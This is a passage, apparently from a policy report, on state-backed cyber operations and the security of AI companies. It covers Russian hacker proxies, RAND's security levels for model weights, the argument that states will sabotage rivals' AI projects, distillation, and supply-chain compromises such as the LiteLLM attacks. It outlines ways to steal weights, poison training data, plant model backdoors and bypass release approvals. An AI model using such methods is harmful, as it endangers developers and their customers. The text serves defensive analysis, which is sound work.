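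Scholars also disagree about whether states can control their proxies. Maurer (2016) proposed a framework for the many ties between states and proxies, and Hakmeh and colleagues build on his broad definition of a proxy as one actor acting for another, with varying degrees of state influence. A state that gives detailed orders leaves evidence, but under a looser arrangement the proxy is free to do things the state never wanted. The political scientists Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan warned in 2016 that proxies could drag their sponsors into crises. Justin Canfil has since argued that proxy conflict in cyberspace may no longer be worthwhile. Florian Egloff compares today's hackers with privateers, the private ships that early modern states licensed to raid their enemies. Proxies raise problems outside Russia too. Deibert (2026), in *The Perils of Privatized Cyberwarfare*, warns that an American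 plan to give companies a larger role will complicate oversight and create counterintelligence risks.

CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn shows how little outsiders can tell about who controls a group. Hakmeh and colleagues place it among the hacktivists, who are mostly self-directed, but American prosecutors say the GRU founded and funded it. The prosecutors accuse the group of damaging the controls of public drinking water systems in several American states, which spilled large amounts of water, and of causing an ammonia leak at a meat plant. If the prosecutors are right, the GRU either took a considerable risk by ordering an ammonia leak in the United States or had lost control of a group it was funding.

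Attacks on utilities have continued. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Low-skill pro-Russian hackers sabotage Western plants, water utilities* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that Russia coordinates volunteers who target utilities across 20 NATO states. Such attacks could interrupt the water and power that data centres need.

### When a state is responsible for a proxy

To hold a state legally responsible for an attack, the victim has to show that the attack counts as the state's own conduct and that it broke international law. The Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, set out when conduct counts as a state's own.

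The GRU is part of the Russian armed forces, so the attack on Viasat counts as Russia's conduct if it has been correctly attributed to the GRU. When a proxy attacks, the main test is whether it was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice requires "effective control", which general support and dependence do not establish. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test of "overall control" to organised groups in armed conflicts.

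Suppose Arvenia, which is at war with Belmark, funds a group of hackers, helps to organise their operations and suggests data centres in neutral Corland as targets. The hackers choose one and disable it. Under the effective control test, Arvenia is probably not responsible unless Corland can show that it directed this particular attack. Under the overall control test, Arvenia's role in organising the operations might be enough. If Arvenia had only tolerated the group or encouraged it, it would not be responsible under either test. It could become responsible later by adopting the attack as its own, but praising the attack would not be enough.

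Some lawyers want a lower threshold. They point out that the present rules date from a time when proxies fought with guns and tanks, which usually only states could supply, whereas anyone can now rent ransomware. Hakmeh and colleagues expect that any change would take years and that states benefiting from the present rules would resist it.

Victims have also been reluctant to use existing rules. Governments have often blamed others for cyberattacks, but Hakmeh and colleagues find that none has explicitly linked a public attribution to a violation of international law. The law is unsettled, the accused state may retaliate, and the evidence may come from intelligence sources the victim wants to protect. Some governments also prefer vague rules because they conduct their own cyber operations.

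Corland may have a better case under the separate duty of due diligence, under which a state should not knowingly let its territory be used for internationally wrongful acts. It could argue that Arvenia knew about the hackers and failed to take reasonable steps to stop them, without having to prove that Arvenia controlled them. If the duty is binding and Arvenia has broken it, Corland may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the offender comply. It might freeze Arvenian assets or perhaps disable the servers the hackers are using.

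States disagree about whether the duty is binding. The idea goes back to a 1949 judgment of the International Court of Justice, and a group of UN experts included it among their voluntary norms for cyberspace in 2015. Most states that have published a position regard it as binding, as do the European Union and the African Union. The United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand don't accept that it is customary law, meaning law that binds states without a treaty. States also haven't settled whether the duty applies only when a government knows about an attack or also when it should have known, or whether governments must prevent attacks as well as stop them.

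Due diligence applies to third countries as well as to the states in conflict. If Arvenian hackers rent servers in Corland to attack Belmark, Corland should act once it knows, as far as its resources allow. A country with many data centres may therefore often need to handle complaints about such attacks. Hakmeh and colleagues recommend helping countries that cannot police their networks and pressing those that choose not to.

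### Arrests and takedowns

Governments have had more success against individual hackers and their equipment than against the Russian state. In Operation Cronos, in February 2024, police from more than ten countries seized the LockBit gang's infrastructure, arrested affiliates, froze cryptocurrency and exposed its internal data. That October, Microsoft and the US Department of Justice seized 107 domains that hackers from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and their criminal proxies had used to steal passwords. Operation Eastwood, in July 2025, took down more than 100 servers in NoName057(16)'s network, and Germany and Spain issued arrest warrants for seven suspected members.

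LockBit was back online within days, but its affiliates no longer trusted it. Its activity fell sharply and has recovered little since. NoName057(16) has proved more durable. *Russian hackers attack Europe for the Motherland* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the group was offering cryptocurrency for attacks on European targets nearly a year after the takedown. In November 2026, Spanish police arrested the alleged leader of the group's first physical cell in the country and seized weapons, ammunition and cryptocurrency wallets, according to *Spain Stops NoName057(16) From Getting a Physical Foothold* (Paganini, 2026).

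LockBit probably suffered more than NoName057(16) because it depended on affiliates who wanted money and needed to believe that the gang could protect their identities. Exposing its records therefore damaged the whole business. NoName057(16) relies on volunteers who need little skill, and it can replace both them and its servers fairly easily. European authorities warned volunteers that they were breaking the law and believed that some of the less committed ones dropped out, but nobody has verified how many.

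Prosecutors have trouble reaching the suspects. The Russian constitution forbids the extradition of citizens, and Stigal remains at large. Suspects who leave Russia, or who never lived there, are easier to arrest and extradite. The United States had Victoria Dubranova extradited, a Ukrainian whom it accuses of working with NoName057(16) and CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn. She has pleaded not guilty. Such cases also take more time and money than many of the countries that proxies attack can spend.

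Hakmeh and colleagues conclude that arrests, sanctions and takedowns have brought tactical successes without lasting damage to the proxy system. They find no public evidence that these measures have changed Moscow's reliance on proxies. One reason they give is that the hosting companies, cryptocurrency exchanges and domain sellers usually survive, so a group that loses its servers can rent others. Another is poor coordination. A criminal investigation can alert a suspect before the sanctions office freezes his money, and a hasty takedown can waste evidence that prosecutors need.

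Their main remedy is to pressure the suppliers in several countries at once. They would also require infrastructure providers to report proxy activity and preserve the evidence, which could bring new duties for data centre operators. Their case is plausible, and there is some evidence that ransomware declined after actions against its infrastructure and finances. But governments have rarely tried this systematically, and hosting companies can move and change their names too.

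### Why the attacks fell short of Moscow's aims

Cyberattacks have not crippled Ukraine's ability to defend itself, although many observers had expected them to. The government has continued to function, the armed forces can communicate, and essential services have kept running, often under emergency conditions. Some attacks still did serious damage, including one in December 2023 that temporarily shut down Kyivstar, the country's largest telephone company.

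Hakmeh and colleagues give several reasons. Ukraine had improved its defences considerably since 2014, partly because it had suffered so many Russian attacks. Western governments and companies helped it detect and recover from intrusions. Russia had also expected a quick victory, and an attack like the one on Viasat is most useful in the opening hours, before the victim finds other ways to communicate. As the war continued, Russian hackers turned more to work that helped at the front, such as breaking into soldiers' phones.

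Ukraine also moved much of its state data abroad. Before the invasion, its rules had kept government data in the country. *The Impact of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict on the Cloud Computing Risk Landscape* describes how government Resolution No. 263 allowed ministries to put data and critical databases in foreign cloud facilities. The paper credits Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and the satellite network Starlink with helping Ukraine adapt Diia, its app for identity documents and public services, to wartime. Microsoft reported in 2022 that an early Russian cruise missile attack had targeted a government data centre. A separate copy abroad would survive both a missile and a wiper in the ministry's own network, much as Maersk's one surviving server, in Ghana, had escaped NotPetya by accident.

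The move's contribution is hard to judge because it coincided with the foreign help and the better defences, and because some of the most detailed accounts come from companies that sell cloud services. Storing data in clouds abroad may also let an attacker who steals an administrator's password reach it from anywhere, and it gives the enemy a reason to attack the host countries. Ukraine's hosts were safe from missiles because Russia was unwilling to strike them, a protection that cloud sites in the Gulf did not have in 2026.

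Other countries may struggle to get the help that Ukraine received from companies. Hakmeh and colleagues warn that companies may become less willing to help as a war goes on, because the costs add up, public outrage fades and their civilian staff risk being taken for combatants. A smaller country with fewer allies would have to arrange and pay for such help before it was attacked.

### What incident databases can show

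Several organisations keep public lists of cyberattacks, which could help measure how far the war has spread, but the lists differ widely in size. *A Global Analysis of Cyber Threats to the Energy Sector* (Sánchez, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2025) compared some of the main ones. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) held 3,329 incidents. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, listed 580, partly because it includes only incidents it considers significant.

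EuRepoC records the countries of attacker and victim in separate columns, but CSIS mentions them only in its descriptions, so Sánchez and colleagues used a language model to extract them. They also used the model to identify energy incidents, and tested this on 200 EuRepoC entries whose sector they already knew. The model classified 84% correctly but missed 23 of the 100 energy incidents, often because the description lacked detail. The AI Incident Database, which collects failures and misuse of AI systems, does not systematically record where attackers or victims are, so it is little use for finding out which states attack AI infrastructure, or where.

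The databases broadly agree that Russia and China are the most common origins of attacks and the United States the most common target. They probably share many sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Counting incidents also hides differences in scale. The Council on Foreign Relations has a single entry for the whole Viasat attack, which lists Russia as the suspected state sponsor. That label is reasonable for an attack by the GRU but would be misleading for hackers whom Moscow merely tolerated.

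Lists of cyberattacks on countries that support Ukraine are probably most complete for the attacks that do least harm. Hacktivists want publicity, so their attacks quickly become known. *Retaliation for supporting Ukraine* (Slychko, 2026), a report for a Ukrainian government agency, describes one such series of attacks by a group called Server Killers on Norway's government sector. Espionage can take longer to come to light because spies try to stay hidden. Since 2022, the GRU had been targeting Western logistics and technology companies involved in aid to Ukraine, but the United States and its allies did not publish a joint warning with the details until May 2025. A count of attacks made in 2023 would have included many website outages but missed much of this campaign.

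The hacktivists' own claims are poor evidence too. NoName057(16) and another group, Z-Pentest, took credit for the supermarket freezer attacks of 2026, and the BBC reported their claims. Shakirov (2026), in *Did Russian Hacktivists Claim Freezer Cyber Attacks?*, found that the groups claimed responsibility only after someone else had suggested they were responsible, and that they offered no evidence. A database that relies on news reports could easily record them as the attackers.

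Even a careful count can be hard to interpret. Ukraine's national response team recorded 48% more incidents in the second half of 2024 than in the first, which could mean more attacks, better detection or both. Databases are more useful for studying timing, such as whether visible attacks on a country increase after it promises weapons to Ukraine. A data centre operator in such a country could use them to decide when to prepare for a flood of traffic.

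## From 2024: AI models and data centres become targets of theft and sabotage

Stuxnet, NotPetya and the Viasat attack were not aimed at AI, but by 2024 the leading AI models had become valuable enough for security specialists to plan for states trying to steal them. Most of the terms these specialists now use come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

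RAND's report covers only the theft of weights. It leaves out attempts to corrupt a model or shut it down, so its ratings are a poor guide to how well a company would withstand sabotage. The computing used to train GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, whereas a thief could run a stolen model for less than a cent per several hundred words. Weights are easier to guard than most of a company's secrets, because the file is terabytes in size and few people need to read all of it.

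### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Many are routine, such as exploiting outdated software or finding a second copy of the weights on a less protected server. Others include bribing an employee, getting an agent hired, picking up the signals that electronic equipment leaks, and sending soldiers to seize the building. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real systems. Some cost little, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an intruder full remote control of a computer.

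RAND also sorts attacks into five classes by the resources behind them. The experts rated how feasible each method was for each class on a scale from 1 to 5. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weakest classes but higher for the strongest attackers, so a company that plans only for criminals may overlook them.

The classes describe operations regardless of who runs them, which makes them useful in conflicts fought through proxies. A criminal gang's operation belongs in a higher class if the gang borrows an intelligence service's tools, and the service may also run many minor operations that belong in a lower class.

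RAND defines each security level by the class of attack it should stop. The staff and budgets in the table come from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which both use RAND's classes.

| Level | What it should stop | Resources behind the attack | Examples of added protection |
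| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Several days and up to $1,000 | Logins with a second proof of identity |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | One professional, a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | About ten professionals, several months and up to $1 million | Fewer people with access; software that makes weights hard to copy |
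| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | The top states can mount over 100 a year | Confidential computing; hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The top states mount only a handful | Weights on a completely isolated network |

A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attacks its level covers. For SL5, the highest level, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) repeats RAND's more cautious wording, that one could plausibly claim the system stops them. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out requirements meant to make it possible by 2028 or 2029.

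The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about how to stop states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable. The lists for SL4 and SL5 are therefore best read as informed guesses.

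RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. But it warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose own intelligence services are willing to hack or break into companies there, so location also matters to a company that rents computing abroad.

### Where the companies stand

The public estimates come mostly from outsiders. According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, no company met SL3 in September 2024. In *Security*, a talk published in May 2025, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have been starting on SL4 measures, and that some were well behind. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force that wants to make SL5 available to American companies, called this a personal estimate. *AI companies have started saying safeguards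 are load-bearing*, an online post, guesses that OpenAI was slightly above SL2 and accepts Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2. It calls xAI's claim that it could stop a motivated thief without state backing "very implausible".

The estimates from 2026 are a little higher. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. On 4 December the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*.

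Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessment without access to the company's internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). But Anthropic had described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using previously unknown flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards in its own August 2026 risk report, and added that no other leading developer could stop them either.

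The apparent rise from SL2 to SL3 may be real, but different people made these estimates with different information. "SL3" can also mean either that a company has adopted the measures on RAND's list or that it would actually stop a criminal gang. None of the estimates puts a company at SL4, which is the point that matters most in a conflict between states.

Stronger security would be expensive. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that the companies would need to isolate systems from outside networks, control suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, notes that these measures could slow the development of new models. A company that adopts them alone may fall behind its competitors, which is a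 reason for governments to get involved. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies should be required to do more. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, want Washington to treat AI companies' security as a government responsibility instead of a private business decision.

### Why know-how is harder to protect than weights

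A thief may need only a developer's techniques, not its model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scheme to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing that language models needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months because of such improvements. At that rate, a developer whose techniques were two years out of date would need eight times as much computing to match the leader, a disadvantage that stealing the leader's techniques could remove.

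Know-how is hard to protect partly because it is compact. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes, and the data centre's hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second. A thief would need about 23 days to copy the weights, which gives the defenders time to notice. Ten pages of notes on how the company trained the model could be sent out in a fraction of a second, and an employee could remember the main points.

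A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its researchers' ideas are spread across code, documents, chat messages and their own heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to obtain such ideas. The experts they consulted thought that even the weakest class of attacker could readily exploit people and sloppy procedures, for example by chatting with a researcher at a conference. Employees can also take documents with them. Thiergart cites a Chinese engineer at Google who left with more than 500 documents on chip design.

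The main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing information so that few people know all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, matched to the same five classes of attacker, with stricter divisions from the second level up. The first two levels are mostly good security practice. The third adds formal rules for classifying information and a programme for detecting disloyal insiders. The top two could require shielded buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

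These restrictions hinder the work they are meant to protect, because researchers make progress partly by talking to one another. Thiergart thinks that compartmentalisation as extreme as that in secret American programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that government clearance is too slow for an industry with so many foreign staff. A company could lose its lead by slowing its own research, as well as through theft.

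It may be reasonable to protect weights more strictly than know-how, an option that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for. Weights are useful to almost any thief who can rent enough computing power to run them. Someone who steals techniques still needs chips, data and time to train a model, so know-how is worth most to a rival with large data centres of its own, which is more likely to be China than a criminal gang.

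In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that unpublished discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. These discoveries differ slightly from what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mean by algorithmic insights, but they are presumably just as easy to steal.

### The argument that states will sabotage their rivals

A state that cannot catch up with a rival by stealing its AI technology might try to sabotage it instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will sabotage a rival's AI project before it can give the rival a decisive advantage. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

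The argument concerns superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Suppose Arvenia is close to building it. If Arvenia keeps control of it, Arvenia may be able to dominate Belmark, perhaps even by making Belmark's nuclear weapons useless. If Arvenia loses control, everyone is in danger. Both outcomes threaten Belmark's survival, so Belmark has a strong reason to stop the project before it is finished.

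Hendrycks and colleagues think Belmark could sabotage Arvenia's AI project fairly easily. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Burying one could make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still damage it. If Arvenia expects sabotage, it has less to gain from racing ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

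They set out the possible attacks as a ladder, from the least to the most aggressive:

1. Espionage, such as reading developers' messages and hacking their phones.
2. Covert sabotage, such as quietly degrading a training run or making chips fail more often. The authors also put the theft of weights here.
3. Open cyberattacks, such as deleting code or disabling the cooling or the power supply.
4. Physical attacks on data centres or the power plants that serve them.
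5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

Covert sabotage is attractive because training runs are unpredictable even without interference. If a model turns out badly because someone poisoned its data or tampered with its weights, the developers may blame bad luck. Such sabotage has been compared to Stuxnet, which is less reassuring for third countries because that worm spread far beyond its target.

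### Detection, escalation and dispersed computing

Belmark can act in time only if it knows how close Arvenia is to superintelligence. A training run that leads to superintelligence may look like any other from outside, and the decisive advance may be a few lines of code, so Belmark might miss the real project or wreck a harmless one. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on AI companies is easy, and that one unknown flaw in the iPhone or the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most of them. They also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. They suggest that AI systems might inspect sites and report only whether each one was following the rules, though they call this idea speculative.

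The reply about spying holds only while AI companies remain poorly protected against states. If Arvenia's developers reached SL5 on RAND's scale, Belmark would know less about their work and might be quicker to assume the worst. Hendrycks and colleagues want weights kept from terrorists but want rival powers to remain able to disrupt each other's projects. That combination looks rather like SL3, which is about where the companies are thought to be now. Thiergart instead wants SL5, because sabotage at the wrong moment might permanently end the United States' lead.

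Arvenia may also respond more violently than Belmark expects. It could take an attack on a power plant as the start of a war, or retaliate against the wrong state. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that the powers explain the escalation ladder to one another beforehand, so that neither mistakes a limited attack for a general one. They also recommend improving cyberattacks so that nobody needs to use missiles, and building large data centres far from cities. These precautions are sensible, but a government that thinks its survival is at stake may skip the lower steps of the ladder.

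Building a data centre in a remote place protects the people who would otherwise have lived next to it, but not customers elsewhere. If Belmark attacks a data centre that a Corland bank uses, the bank loses its service wherever the data centre is. The authors hope that greater openness would let states spare sites that only run consumer services. That would be hard where one data centre both trains models and serves customers, or where the attack spreads through software that other sites share.

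The threat works best against a project that depends on one enormous site. If developers could train across many smaller sites, or needed much less computing, Belmark would have to attack many places at once, some of them perhaps in neutral countries. A project with saved copies of its model elsewhere could also restart after an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AI computing is still heavily concentrated in large data centres, and suggest that inspections could help if this changes. But they present mutual sabotage as a route to stability without long treaty negotiations, and inspections of scattered sites would probably need a treaty.

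States clearly have reasons to spy on a rival's AI projects and perhaps to disrupt them. The argument that fear of sabotage will make any of them hold back is much less convincing, especially if covert attacks look like ordinary faults and the victim never learns what its rival can do.

### Is AI already a leading target?

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. It also quotes the head of Strider, which sells intelligence about state-backed threats, as saying that big technology companies are targeted "in the same way" as countries. The hiring shows that the companies are worried. Strider may well know of attacks that are not public, but it also profits from such worries.

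The most prominent figure comes from the American security company CrowdStrike, which in a June 2026 report on the technology sector attributed over 58% of state-sponsored intrusions against technology firms to groups linked to China. China has historically denied cyberespionage. Even if every attribution is correct, the figure covers only state-sponsored intrusions, not attacks by ordinary criminals. It also does not show what proportion of Chinese intrusions target technology firms, let alone AI.

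China's 58% share of these intrusions in CrowdStrike's data does not show how many of the intruders were after model weights. The share would also rise if Russian and North Korean hackers lost interest in technology firms while Chinese activity stayed the same. Technology firms include many businesses that have little to do with AI, and spies sometimes break into them mainly to reach their customers, as the SolarWinds attackers did. CrowdStrike, like other security companies, also has much more information about some victims than others.

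Reports about AI and espionage often describe AI as a weapon rather than a target. On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to break into American agencies, including sensitive CIA and FBI networks. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) likewise describes attackers who use AI, from state services to lone individuals. That same month China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as risks to his country's infrastructure. He did not allege that anyone had used them against China, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). Models with such abilities are worth stealing, which makes attacks on their developers more likely, but none of these reports is evidence of such an attack.

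The known incidents at AI companies are more modest. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about its technology. In April 2026 Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had obtained an access key and used its models, including Mythos Preview, for purposes outside their assigned work. Nobody took model weights or breached the core networks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In 2024 RAND knew of one case, or arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Those models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, and neither leak was a break-in by a state.

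States may have broken into AI companies without the public knowing. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. AI companies are probably already a serious intelligence target, but the published figures do not show how they rank against telephone companies, arms makers or government ministries. To compare them, researchers would need to know what the intruders were after, which most victims have good reasons not to disclose.

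### Distillation and intrusion

Disputes about stolen AI often concern distillation rather than a break-in. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The developer needs only accounts with the company that sells access. The weights never leave the data centre, and the developer gets an imitation that may be poor at tasks the questions did not cover. RAND still includes distillation among its 38 methods because it was concerned with mimicry of models as well as copying.

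On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that one American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

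The Chinese officials have a point, since distillation is common and not in itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing products, so distillation for that purpose can break a contract. Even if the accusation is correct, it is not evidence that the six companies hacked anyone.

Politicians who talk about theft can easily blur the distinction between distillation and stolen weights. In October 2026 the US congressman Ro Khanna warned that Chinese theft of advanced AI models could undermine America's technological lead, which could refer to either. The two need different defences, because isolating the weights does not prevent distillation as long as the company sells the model's answers. To limit distillation, the company has to cap how many questions each customer can ask and look for groups of accounts that seem to be collecting training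 data, though a determined developer can respond by opening more accounts.

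## 2025–2026: Compromise through shared AI software, training data and models

Attackers can avoid much of the work of breaking into a company's systems, for example to steal model weights, by tampering with something the company will download anyway, such as a software package, training data or another developer's model. In 2026 several altered packages reached AI companies and their customers within hours. A backdoor planted through training data could last much longer, but most of the evidence for that comes from experiments.

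### The layers beneath one AI service

Suppose a bank in Corland has an AI assistant that answers employees' questions and writes code for them. The bank depends on outside suppliers for nearly every part of it. Some of the software comes in containers, which bundle a program with the files it needs. The assistant also needs drivers, which let the operating system use devices such as GPUs, and firmware, the lowest-level software, which is stored in the hardware.

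| Layer | Who supplies it | How widely others share it | What a compromise could give an attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Application and agent tools | The bank, software vendors and volunteers | Thousands of companies use the popular ones | Keys to paid AI services, and any system the assistant can use |
| Model | An AI company, or a volunteer who modified its model | Anyone can download an open model | Answers or code that serve the attacker |
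| Training data | Websites, public code repositories and data sellers | Many developers copy the same web pages | A backdoor in every model that learns it |
| Machine-learning libraries | Large companies and volunteers | Most AI projects use one of a few, such as PyTorch | Passwords, data and weights that the program can read |
| Containers and drivers | Chip makers, cloud companies and volunteers | Most servers with the same make of chip | Control of a server, including other customers' work |
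| Firmware and chips | A few designers, factories and server makers | Whole generations of servers | Control that can survive reinstalling everything above |

An AI assistant usually connects to other systems with API keys, which programs use instead of passwords. Kurtz and Krawiecka warn in *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) that these keys often give broad, lasting access. They estimate that companies have more than 80 accounts used by machines and programs for every human account.

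Attackers have already tampered with models and libraries. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes more than 100 malicious models found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The models exploited Pickle, a file format that can run hidden code as soon as someone loads the file, and researchers were still finding such models a year later. In late 2022, someone uploaded a package called torchtriton, the same name as a component of PyTorch's test versions, to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store of Python software. The standard installer preferred the PyPI copy, which stole files from users' home directories.

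Known attacks on the bottom two layers are rarer, but researchers have found serious flaws there. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the software that connects containers to Nvidia's GPUs. A malicious container could use it to take over the whole server, which is most dangerous in a cloud where several customers share a server. In March 2025 another company, Eclypsium, disclosed a flaw in firmware that several large manufacturers use for baseboard management controllers. It let attackers bypass the login, and in June CISA confirmed that attackers had exploited it.

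Packages near the top are the easiest to attack, since almost anyone can publish one and many users install new versions automatically. Altering a chip is harder because it requires access to its design or to a factory, but the owner may have to replace the chip to fix the problem.

### Two attacks on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source AI gateway that lets a program call more than a hundred language models through one interface. It needs its users' keys to those models, so it is an obvious target for anyone trying to steal keys.

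The attackers of March 2026 first compromised Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws, and through it obtained the token that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI. On 24 March they published two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first report came 1 hour 19 minutes after upload, and the quarantine 2 hours 32 minutes after upload. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) says the packages were live for about 40 minutes. Dholakia and Jaff run LiteLLM, but PyPI is probably the better source because it imposed the quarantine.

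Even that fairly quick discovery was partly luck. According to the security company Trend Micro, a bug made the malware start endless copies of itself, which crashed a machine and exposed the malware.

Users and their automated systems downloaded the compromised versions more than 119,000 times. At the usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, LiteLLM would have had some 258,000 installs from PyPI in that time, so nearly half took the newest version by default. Most of the others used a pinned version, meaning one specified in advance. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that its official container image, which pinned its components, was unaffected.

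Download counts are a poor measure of victims, because one company's build system may fetch the same package hundreds of times a day. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, puts the number of organisations whose credentials may have been exposed at 2,500. Australian investigators estimate that the attackers' whole campaign, which included the LiteLLM attack, compromised more than 1,000 organisations and exposed more than 500,000 credentials. The two counts of organisations need not conflict, because an organisation's credentials can be exposed without anyone breaking into its systems.

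This looks like ordinary crime. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators blame a group called TeamPCP and that Australian police charged two men from the Perth area in August 2026. Police accuse them of being "principal participants" who were paid in cryptocurrency. Some victims later faced extortion, according to an FBI advisory cited in *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* (Vicens, 2026). Nobody has publicly linked the group to a government.

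LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March, but an attacker got in again in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), written by two people who work for the company, traces the attack to 27 May, when an internal tool's master key ended up in a public code repository. The company soon noticed and removed the file containing the key, but never revoked the key itself. On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the tool, which held a login token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, where the company keeps its code.

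The attacker used the owner's powers to steal two engineers' tokens, then tried to get a malicious change through the normal approval process. When that failed, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions. Releases normally needed approval from an account locked to a device in LiteLLM's office. That week, however, the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release, which the attacker could now do with the stolen tokens. Jensen and Wang admit that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

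The malicious version appeared at 11:40 UTC on 21 October. PyPI froze it after 1 hour 43 minutes, but the container images stayed up for almost another hour because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected computer, even if the program was unrelated to LiteLLM.

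Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon cloud logins. Criminals do this to run AI services at someone else's expense, which is the most likely motive here too. But the attacker is still unidentified, and a state-backed group that could not buy access to those models could use the logins in the same way.

### Axios and the North Korean link

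Axios is a JavaScript library that programs use to send requests over the web. It has more than 100 million downloads a week, and Datadog Security Labs counts 174,000 other packages that depend on it. AI companies use it too, although it is not AI software.

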